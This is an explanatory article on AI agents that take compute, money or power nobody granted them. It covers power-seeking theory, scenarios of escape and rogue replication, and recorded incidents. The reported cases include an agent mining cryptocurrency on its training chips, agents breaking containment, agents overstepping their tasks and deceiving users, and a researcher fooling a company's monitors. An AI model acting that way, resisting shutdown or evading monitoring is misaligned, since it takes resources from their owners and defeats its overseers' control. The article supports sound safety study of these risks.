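# Rogue AI systems that acquire resources, and whether strict early regulation could prevent them

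## What runaway and rogue AI mean, and which resources are at stake

A rogue AI system acts outside what its developer or operator authorised, in a way they cannot readily stop. A runaway AI system uses more and more resources because nothing in its goal or surroundings stops the growth. Some researchers fear a system that is both, one that takes computing power, money or electricity nobody granted it and keeps doing so after people try to shut it down. Some of these concerns are based on events that engineers have logged and others on laboratory tests, but the gravest rest on argument alone. They have prompted proposals to cap the computing power used to train any AI system, track the chips, restrict the electricity supply of data centres and keep a means of emergency shutdown ready.

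### The parts of an AI agent

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output is useful. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Shutting down one running copy of a model therefore does not affect copies elsewhere.

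A language model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools to do things such as run code or browse the web. A harness turns the model into an agent. It is the program around the model that supplies memory, tools and instructions. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the agent model ROME, describes a harness with a to-do file that the agent reads and updates between sessions, sub-agents that take over parts of a complex task, connections to outside tools and databases, and checks that intercept destructive commands. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. An agent's ability to affect the world starts with the tools and permissions in its harness.

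Compute means computing power, measured either by the chips that supply it or by the total number of operations they perform. The usual unit for a training run is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal places, such as 0.37 times 12.5. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ of these a second. Ten thousand such chips, running nonstop for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would perform 10¹⁵ × 10⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ operations, or about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer needs to train the model only once, and running a finished copy takes far less hardware. An agent that steals the weights can use the model without repeating the training, so a limit on training is quite different from a limit on operation.

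### One without the other

Suppose a delivery firm tells an agent to keep improving its routes and gives it a cloud account with no spending limit. The routes can nearly always be improved slightly, so the agent rents ten machines, then a hundred, then a thousand. This agent is runaway but not rogue, because each rental is within its permission and the machines stop when the owner sees the bill and closes the account. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested whether agents would replicate themselves when given a similarly innocent job. They were asked to balance the load on an AI service, where adding another copy of the system is an ordinary engineering fix. The researchers expect trouble when an agent disregards resource quotas or instructions against proliferation.

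An agent that copies itself, against orders, to a single outside server and stays there is rogue, but its resource consumption does not grow. The term "rogue deployment" does not imply growth either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines it as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission", and that set can be any size.

Real events fit these categories less neatly. During ROME's reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for results), the agent used some of the chips provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, without being prompted to. This was plainly outside its authority. But *Let It Flow* gives no quantities and describes no growth, and the engineers still controlled the servers. Their main difficulty was recognizing what was happening, since they first suspected a misconfiguration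 or an outside intruder.

Other writers define rogue AI differently. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. ROME's mining would not meet that definition, but an obedient system in the hands of a mass murderer would, and Bengio treats that as the simplest case. The test in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is whether people can still "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries for a common, clear definition of loss of control and found none. The lack of a common definition has legal consequences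 because California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report. A test based on authority has the practical advantage that people can apply it to a small event, before anyone has come to harm. Without the second condition, that people cannot readily stop the system, the test would also cover a good deal of trivial overreach.

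### Four scenarios

Most of the discussion concerns four situations, which differ in how far the agent has got and how much evidence there is for each.

In an internal diversion, an agent inside an AI company uses the company's own computers for work that nobody assigned. It does not need to escape, because the chips and the weights are already there. METR, a research organisation that assesses AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected their plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. METR was assessing what agents could do, and did not conclude that any company had a rogue deployment running.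 It disclosed that the companies could redact their own information or leave the exercise silently.

A self-funding escape begins when an agent gets beyond its developer's control, sets up a working copy of itself on an outside machine without human help (self-replication) and finds the money to keep that machine running. Money matters because, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) explains, today's agents typically run on compute and tools from a human operator, who can end them by withdrawing support. An agent that could earn an income and buy compute with it would no longer depend on any one person. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent copies its weights to outside machines over several weeks, before an evaluation that might lead to its modification. By the time researchers try to isolate the original,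 several copies are running, and the agent pays for more by collecting rewards for reporting software flaws.

A single escaped copy of an AI system may disappear when its server fails or its money runs out. An entrenched population is harder to deal with because it has enough copies in enough places to survive such losses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "rogue replication" and says it is difficult to stop partly because no party has the authority to shut down all the copies once they have spread across machines with different owners. The precautions it suggests for a deploying organisation include capping resources, the number of agents and cumulative spending, and not deploying agents capable of such replication. It also says the problem is at the edge of what a deploying organisation can handle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research combining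 cryptocurrency and AI, uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" and says they might hold cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts.

Disempowerment is the most extreme case. A system far more capable than any of today's takes so many resources that people lose the power to decide what happens to them, or the material means to live. In Bengio's example, an AI turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure to better pursue a goal people gave it. This scenario is supported only by argument, and experts disagree sharply about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the science with Bengio as its lead author, some consider outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The review lists three conditions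 that would have to hold at the same time: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it against human control, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. An agent that mines cryptocurrency on its trainers' chips is some evidence about propensity and opportunity, but very little evidence about the capability that disempowerment would require.

### What each resource is for

*Signals in the Noise* lists compute, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure as the resources a power-seeking agent might accumulate. An agent that exists only as software needs them in a rough order.

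Chips are the first resource at stake, because an AI model can't run without them. With more chips, an agent can run more copies of itself, use more computation on each problem, or train a successor. Hardware is the scarce part, since an extra copy of an artificial mind otherwise costs almost nothing, as Bostrom (2003) observed in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Money is the most flexible resource because it can be used to rent chips, buy services and hire people. An agent can sometimes do without money by using accounts and credentials, meaning passwords, digital keys and standing permissions. With a stolen key to a company's cloud account, for example, it can use the company's machines at the company's expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes access (the channels open to a system) from permissions (what the system may do through those channels,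 such as run code, make payments or open accounts). A customer-service chatbot has little of either, but an agent that manages cloud servers may have enough of both to start copying itself without breaking into anything.

Electricity usually comes with the chips, because an agent on somebody else's server draws power through the owner's meter. Power becomes a separate problem only if a system tries to acquire more chips than existing buildings can run, since somebody then has to build a data centre and connect it to the grid. Bengio estimates that a cluster of 10,000 chips for training large models uses on the order of a million watts, compared with about 12 watts for a human brain.

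Building requires human help or robots good enough to replace it, as do many smaller tasks, such as repairing a machine or passing an identity check. People might help because they are paid, because they are deceived, or because they want to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that users with strong emotional attachments to AI systems will try to remove those systems' restrictions. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might talk its handlers into releasing it.

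### From the paperclip example to the incidents of 2026

The best-known example of a machine with unlimited demand for resources comes from the same paper by Bostrom. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He imagined one whose sole goal was to make as many paperclips as possible and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Well-meaning programmers might create it by making a mistake when they design its goals, and it would then turn the Earth, followed by growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The machine is runaway because "as many as possible" has no end point, and rogue because it resists correction. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested a variant closer to present concerns, in which a machine seizes the world's resources to build computers that can solve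 a famous mathematical problem.

Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be smallest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", and he did not offer the paperclips as a reason to slow down. He expected superintelligence to arrive eventually if it was feasible at all, and he thought it could help against other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

For some twenty years this remained a thought experiment. Its more general form, that agents with very different final goals would find resources useful, is called instrumental convergence. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, dates a change to the end of 2024, when Apollo Research and another safety group published tests of whether leading systems could and would evade human control. The ROME team reported its mining episode a year later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March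 to June, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their bounds or deceived people to finish the task or appear to. Overstepping, as the report defines it, includes using resources an agent was not meant to have. The report also noted that METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In July 2026 hundreds of agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their containment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All these agents had ordinary tasks and went outside their permissions while working on them. None was a superintelligence or had a goal like the one in Bostrom's thought experiment.

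### Ordinary demand for electricity

Data centres also use more electricity each year simply because companies build them and customers pay for their services. A firm signs a contract with a utility, receives a bill, and can switch the machines off. Neighbours and regulators know whom to complain to. When an agent takes compute without permission, the owner of the chips pays without having agreed to, and nobody is accountable for the decision. An enormous data centre may be entirely authorised, and an agent may steal only a few hours on one server, so size is a poor guide to whether the use is authorised.

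Demand can do damage even when it results from people's choices. Bengio compares corporations to misaligned AI systems because they pursue profit as a stand-in for the public good and lobby to change the rules when the two diverge. A critic of the AI industry might well call its demand for power runaway in that looser sense. But the remedies are prices, planning decisions and elections, which all influence people who can change their minds.

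Both kinds of consumption can occur in the same buildings, because the data centres that people willingly pay for hold the chips an escaped agent would need. A meter reading alone cannot separate the agent's work from anyone else's. The hardest case is when people approve the consumption themselves. *Signals in the Noise* gives an example in which an agent gets more compute by submitting requests that look legitimate. If the staff approve them, the company has chosen to use the electricity and will pay for it, but it has agreed to a purpose the agent made up, which does not authorise the real one.

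## Why a system might seek resources it was not given

The agents behind the incidents of 2026 had ordinary tasks, and so did the imaginary chess-playing robot that Omohundro (2008) used to introduce the argument about resource-seeking. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though its designers wanted it only to play chess well.

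Researchers have offered two explanations for why an AI agent might seek resources it was not given. The agent might reason that extra resources would help with its task, or its training might have rewarded acquiring resources so often that it does so out of habit, without such reasoning. The literature on both explanations describes agents as having goals and valuing outcomes. These terms refer to the outcomes that an agent's choices promote and do not imply that it has feelings.

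### The argument from usefulness

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general argument its best-known statement. Combined with the chess robot, it has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal and chooses the actions that best promote it.
2. Extra resources would make most final goals easier to achieve.
3. The agent is capable enough to recognise this and to get hold of the resources.
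4. Nothing in its goal counts heavily enough against taking them from other people.

If all four hold, the agent will take resources that nobody granted it, whatever its final goal happens to be.

Resources often help in mundane ways. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, points out that the chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors. It could get the computing power by breaking into computers and the money by robbing banks. The robot also does better by acting early, because it then has longer to use what it takes and can keep competitors from taking it first. Bostrom listed acquiring resources among several similarly useful intermediate goals, along with self-preservation, cognitive improvement, better technology and protecting the agent's final goal from change.

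The argument is alarming because of its premise about other people, which Bostrom supports with the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, making the robot cleverer will not by itself make it respect property. If its goal includes only chess, harm to a bank's customers who lose their savings does not count against that goal.

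The premises leave open how far the robot would go, which depends on how much it would gain and how likely it is to be caught. If it already wins 99 games in 100, a bigger computer could add at most one more win, and a 2% chance that its owners would catch it and scrap it would outweigh that gain. If it wins half its games and could win nine in ten with stolen hardware, theft would improve its expected results at any risk of capture below about 44%, since 0.9 × 0.56 is roughly 0.5. By this argument, trouble is most likely when a task is hard and the agent lacks resources. A system would keep acquiring resources without limit only if each addition kept helping it reach its goal.

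### A region the agent does not value

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model in 2016. As Tarsney (2025) describes it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the model's world consists of separate regions. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among them, which changes the state of each region and determines what resources the agent will have at the next step.

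An agent can have reason to take resources from a region that plays no part in its goal. Suppose an agent values a factory's output but places no value on a forest. It has 10 units of resources, and each unit spent in the factory makes one product. If it leaves the forest alone, it makes 10 products. If it spends 2 units felling the forest and sells the timber for 6, it has 8 + 6 = 14 units for the factory and makes 14 products. The agent therefore fells the forest, since doing so increases output and destroys nothing it values.

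The agent's indifference to the region therefore does not protect it. The forest survives only if felling it takes more resources than the timber is worth, or if the agent's goal gives the forest enough weight. Fences and guards work by increasing the resources needed to fell it. In the scenarios that concern AI companies, the forest might be another department's chips or a stranger's cloud account. The agent could use these up without being hostile to their owner.

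How much this proves depends on how closely the real world resembles the model. Tarsney objects that the model relies on particular rules for how regions change and how resources renew, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold across a wide range of situations.

### Counting outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what the best course of action in a particular environment would be for most possible goals. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite list of states, each carrying a reward. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to a new state with a known probability. A policy is a complete rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

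A small case shows how their theorem works. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one outcome, say permanent shutdown, and the right path keeps n other outcomes open. If all n + 1 outcomes are equally likely to be the agent's favourite, each has a probability of 1/(n + 1). The right path leads to n of them, so it holds the favourite with probability

n × 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

If an agent's goal is equally likely to rank any available outcome first, and staying on leads to only one outcome, the agent is as likely to prefer shutdown as to avoid it. The probability that it avoids shutdown rises to 2/3 if staying on leads to two outcomes, 90% with nine, and 99% with 99. The agent does not need any particular aversion to shutdown, because few goals would rank that one outcome above all the others.

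*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and immediately be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit has it in the other four, so the player should stay alive in two thirds of the cases.

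The theorem does not require equal odds. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If each long-run outcome on the left has its own matching outcome on the right, at least as many shuffled assignments favour right as favour left. As a result, agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid shutdown when shutdown is a single state with no exit and other lasting outcomes are available.

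These authors also give power an exact meaning: the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, they define it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the total reward that the best policy could collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. As γ approaches 1, a state from which the agent can choose between two such states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

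Money and compute fit this definition of power because they help with many goals. But Turner and colleagues' proofs concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and the researchers only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

### Where the count goes wrong

The theorem covers optimal agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely. In real tasks, much is hidden from the agent, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary world where the agent has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ possible actions, and in a certain state only two of them lead to two particular outcomes. In theory those outcomes add to the agent's power, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find them.

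The action that gives an agent more power is not always the better choice either. The same paper constructs a world in which going one way gives a power of 3/4 and going another way gives 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time. It leads to three final outcomes, but the other way reaches two of them by a shorter route. An agent whose favourite outcome is one of those two does best to take that route.

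Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality and showed that the same tendency appears in any decision procedure that people can redirect in enough ways, including some that choose partly at random. If every setting that makes the agent choose A corresponds to n different settings that make it choose B, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. The result does not apply to a procedure that always picks the same action, whatever its settings, but such a procedure would make a poor general-purpose assistant. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful training methods will also be easier to redirect.

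A deeper difficulty is that the theorem's result depends on what counts as one outcome. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state it does something different and pointless, such as counting sheep. If the left side of the fork leads to 91 such states and the right side to nine ordinary outcomes, the right side's share of outcomes falls from 90% to 9%. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then choose Dreamland.

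Thorstad suggests that defenders of the theorem could reply in two ways. They could accept the result, which would give engineers an easy way to make agents harmless, or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. The second reply is more plausible, but it means that counting states was never a reliable guide to what an agent would do. The intuition about resources still partly holds, because compute and money open up outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals, but the precise figure of n/(n + 1) is unjustified because it depends on how somebody chose to divide up the possibilities.

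Thorstad also questions why shuffled goals matter. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he narrowly avoided becoming one, because his upbringing did not assign the numbers at random. Training does not assign an AI system's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is then about how reliably training shapes goals, and theorems about shuffled rewards cannot settle it.

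### Biases rather than guarantees

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed that an agent's goals are random and asked what would follow. He found that such goals bias the agent's choices, without guaranteeing them, towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires and keeping more choices available later. He found no bias towards acquiring resources or surviving. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes him as saying that "we should not give better than even odds" to choices that promote survival.

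These results weaken the simple inference that a system that keeps its options open will take everything. Thorstad uses Gallow's observation that disempowering people might reduce a system's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. A trading agent, for example, would have nobody to trade with.

Clark replies that for some goals, the argument does not depend on a random draw, because the incentive follows from the task itself. If a task takes a week, shutting the agent down partway through makes the task less likely to be completed. This is correct, and the same is true of taking away the compute on which the agent is already running, but it does not show that the agent needs more compute than it has. Clark also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction. The argument applies only to an agent that treats its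 goal as settled. An agent that is uncertain what its operators want can learn something from being corrected, so it may have reason to let them intervene.

### Wanting, taking and taking everything

Much of the dispute comes from conflating claims of very different strength. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that resources would help with many goals, the claim that many agents will pursue them, and the claim that many agents will pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

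He illustrates the difference with his own finances. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek to rule the world, and most find the prospect unappealing. Anyone who predicts catastrophe must therefore show that an agent's other values will be too weak to restrain it.

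People who expect a system to seek resources it was not given usually argue that it is hard to specify what we want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined people asking an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the AI giving everyone tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad answers that modern language models understand instructions much better than this. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, then asked whether it would consider infecting everybody. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

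That exchange is weak evidence about agents, because answering an ethical question in one message is a different task from working for hours towards a result that training has rewarded. The overstepping METR found on hard tasks is evidence that agents sometimes pursue resources, but it gives little reason to think they pursue them to the point of catastrophe.

The four scenarios depend on this argument to different degrees. An internal diversion requires only that an agent pursue resources, as when it diverts its developer's chips to finish a job. A self-funding escape also requires the agent to keep acquiring resources after its original support ends. Only disempowerment requires the strongest claim. Thorstad's objections therefore weaken the case for the gravest scenario but have little effect on the case for the smaller ones.

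### When power gives no prediction

Tarsney looks for what is true in the thesis without assuming Markov decision processes. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries. The agent has unknown, randomly generated goals and always picks the option with the best expected result.

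Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers all the same lotteries plus some more, and will almost certainly choose the first if the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or compute come close to extending the set this way, although treating them as useful for every goal is somewhat idealised. The result also implies that the agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

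But most real choices involve a trade-off, and then it may be impossible to rank the options by power. A version of Tarsney's proof with four outcomes shows why. One option, the veto, lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other option, the boost, lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

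| The agent's goal | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome is good except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should take the veto, and one that is hard to please should take the boost. We can't say which option a random agent is more likely to take without knowing something about how its goals arose. Tarsney proves that every possible definition of power has this problem, including any single numerical score. So the thesis is partly true but will often fail to predict what an agent will do.

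The thesis that agents tend to seek power predicts their behavior better when near-absolute power is within reach. An agent that could gain the power to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would face hardly any trade-off, because that power would be useful whether its goals were easy or hard to satisfy. It would pass up the chance only if seeking power had very serious downsides or its prospects were already excellent. In a crowded world where others can resist even the strongest party, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Tarsney thinks the thesis may then be of relatively little use in predicting how agents will behave.

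Today's agents work under supervision on somebody else's servers and are nowhere near absolute power, so their restraint is poor evidence of how a far more capable system would act. The same reasoning suggests that spreading resources and authority among many parties would reduce both the temptation and the damage.

One agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. They all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and stop giving way. Competition for chips is usually more like this conflict, because a chip doing an agent's unauthorised work is not available for its owner's work.

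### Resource-grabbing as a learned habit

Reinforcement learning could lead an agent to take resources it was not given even if it had no understanding of what they are for, whereas all these arguments assume it has some. An agent attempts a task many times, an automatic check rewards the attempts that finish it, and training makes the actions in those attempts more likely. If the check examines only the final result, an attempt that used somebody else's server earns the same reward as one that stayed within the agent's quota.

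Suppose an agent borrows an extra server without permission in 10% of its early attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, while attempts within the quota succeed 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 60 succeed with borrowing and 270 succeed without it, so borrowing accounts for 18% of the successes. If the next version of the agent imitates the successes, it borrows 18% of the time. After four such rounds, it borrows 64% of the time, even though nobody asked it to and it never needed to reason about why servers are useful.

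The agent also does not necessarily adopt the reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward changes a network's weights, and so its later behaviour, but does not ensure that the network will aim at reward in new situations. The network might instead acquire a narrower tendency that happened to accompany success. Researchers call this mismatch goal misgeneralisation.

Thorstad describes two toy experiments in which agents pursued resources to excess. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but the agent had learned to gather them regardless. In the other experiment, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and it chopped them down as fast as it could. In new surroundings, nothing checked this habit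 in time, and it led to deforestation.

Thorstad doubts that such results carry over to language models, because both agents were very simple. A system trained on text about almost every area of human knowledge meets far more situations, so it is less likely to make crude mistakes, and GPT-4o could readily explain why hoarding keys would be a poor strategy. The point about breadth is a good one, but broad training also includes many tasks on which extra compute or permissions would help. If the checks ignore how the agent obtained these resources, training on more tasks would strengthen the habit of acquiring them.

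A system can also reason deliberately about how to pursue a goal it learned in training. In a 2023 analysis summarised by Clark, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered all the goals consistent with an agent's training and argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their formal argument assumes that training gives the agent a goal. If it does, the agent could plan as effectively for a goal it acquired by accident as for one a designer chose.

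The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has imagined a case in which habit and reasoning together lead a model to seek resources. Developers train a model in 2030 to look up information that will help with its tasks, but only when a request calls for it. A user asks it for everything it can find about physics. It stops after five or ten facts, so the user runs it in a loop for several weeks. A language model's output depends on the text that came before, which by now is a long record of the model fetching information. This pattern grows strong enough to override its safety training. The model then works out that it could search faster with more computing power, and it breaks into machines with suitable chips to run thousands of copies of itself.

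Steinhardt offered this as one of four vignettes, all of which assume a system with superhuman hacking skills. For each, he estimated a probability between 3% and 20% that something like it was possible. In this story, the model seeks information out of habit, then seeks resources because it reasons that they would help it get more. The least convincing step is the move from looking things up to breaking into other computers. Repetition can explain why the model keeps making queries, but hacking is a new kind of action, which the model must either plan or have learned elsewhere in its training.

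### Telling reasoning from habit

The difference matters because the remedies differ. A developer can weaken a habit by changing the checks so that rule-breaking attempts get no reward, even when they succeed. An agent that reasons about resources may find a route that the new checks do not cover. Restraining it requires giving it values that weigh against theft, or an environment where theft would not help it achieve its goals.

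To find out which is at work, researchers would have to change the agent's circumstances and see whether its behaviour follows the usefulness of a resource or its own training history. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change in circumstances | If the agent reasons about usefulness | If it acts from habit |
|---|---|---|
| A new resource would help, but taking it never earned a reward in training | It seeks the resource | It leaves the resource alone |
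| A familiar resource no longer helps with the task | It stops collecting | It goes on collecting, like the agent with the keys |
| Detection becomes more likely, or the benefit shrinks | It takes less | Its behaviour changes little |
| Developers penalise one method of getting resources | It looks for another method | It uses that method less and does not replace it |

An agent's written reasoning can also help explain why it sought resources, particularly if the need for more compute appears there before the agent looks for it. But a model can write a plausible reason for an action that training had already made likely, and it can leave out a consideration that affected its choice. Comparing earlier versions of the model is a useful check. If borrowing rose steadily during training on tasks where it was rewarded, habit is the more likely explanation.

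Some agents will give mixed results. Training on thousands of different tasks could teach a general habit of asking what would help and then getting it, and in most tests that habit would look the same as reasoning. METR's finding about hard tasks is also ambiguous. A reasoning agent has more to gain from extra resources when a task is difficult, but difficult tasks are also the ones on which training would most often have rewarded overstepping. The log of a single incident, such as ROME's mining on its training chips, cannot distinguish habit from reasoning either, because the tests require the same agent to face the choice again under different conditions.

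## Recorded cases of agents taking computing resources

Most of the evidence about agents taking computing resources that nobody granted them comes from the ROME team's account of the mining, the incidents METR collected while assessing four AI companies, and the reports on the attack on Hugging Face. The companies that built the agents hold most of the logs, so outsiders can check some of these cases much better than others.

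### ROME's mining

*Let It Flow*, a paper dated 31 December 2025, describes an episode that occurred while the ROME team was training its agent on Alibaba's cloud service. The first sign of trouble came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. More violations followed over several training runs, with no obvious pattern in their timing.

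The engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which the agent ran code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that caused the traffic. None of its tasks required those steps.

The mining left less compute for training and raised its cost. In the instance the team considered most striking, the agent also opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let somebody control the machine remotely. ROME was not an especially strong model. The finished version completed about a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, so an agent apparently doesn't need great skill to divert chips it can already access.

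The team's account omits how many chips the mining used and for how many hours, which currency was being mined, and who owned the outside address and the wallet that would have received the proceeds. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the mining made money, or for whom.

These gaps also make it harder to rule out other causes. The timing is good evidence against an ordinary break-in, because an independent intruder would be unlikely to keep to the agent's schedule. It is weaker evidence against an attacker who worked through the agent. A malicious file in a code repository can lead an agent to run commands not mentioned in its prompt, and the team drew practice tasks from more than 20,000 repositories. The engineers later planted such files to test the agent, so they knew of this danger, but they did not report checking whether anything similar had set off the original episodes.

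They also did not explain when or why the mining stopped. They searched the logs of the whole dataset for unsafe behaviour and built new training examples in which an agent meets a hidden hazard and safely avoids it. Their account of the episode includes no figures on whether this worked.

Press accounts sometimes need checking against *Let It Flow*, the only first-hand source, because the story is easy to embellish. The paper describes no copy of ROME running outside the team's servers, no known earnings and no plan by the agent to pay for its own survival.

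### METR's assessment of four companies

The ROME team found its agent's behaviour by accident. METR searched for similar behaviour at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR read its models' unedited written reasoning and gave it non-public information about how staff used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which of its non-public information could be published, and then wrote the public report. It assessed companies instead of individual models at their release because a company may use a model internally without ever selling it.

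METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. According to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who summarised the findings, METR's researcher at Anthropic collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for evading the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

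The same researcher, David Rein, supplied much of the evidence on agents' opportunities to take computing resources. He spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was a hostile AI model trying to start a rogue deployment. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. This matters because today's most advanced models do their hard thinking in written text, which a company can monitor. Wiblin reports that the gaps Rein found might have let an agent run about one copy of an existing frontier model unnoticed. If a model went on to attempt anything substantial, Rein expected Anthropic to catch it within days, or weeks at most.

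METR concluded that agents could start small rogue deployments but not make them robust. An agent could plausibly take roughly the compute available to the employee it was working for and run other agents on it. METR judged that it could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep one going once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The evidence on motive includes 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes where they came from:

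| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the shared models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published documents on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

METR scored each of the 44 incidents for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

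The total is a poor measure of how often such incidents happen. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it considered cheating, but included only the most interesting. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases, which may only mean that it publishes more about its models' failures than other companies do. METR could not rule out that companies had missed or withheld much worse incidents. It graded the cases by severity, not by what the agent took, so the total does not show how many involved compute.

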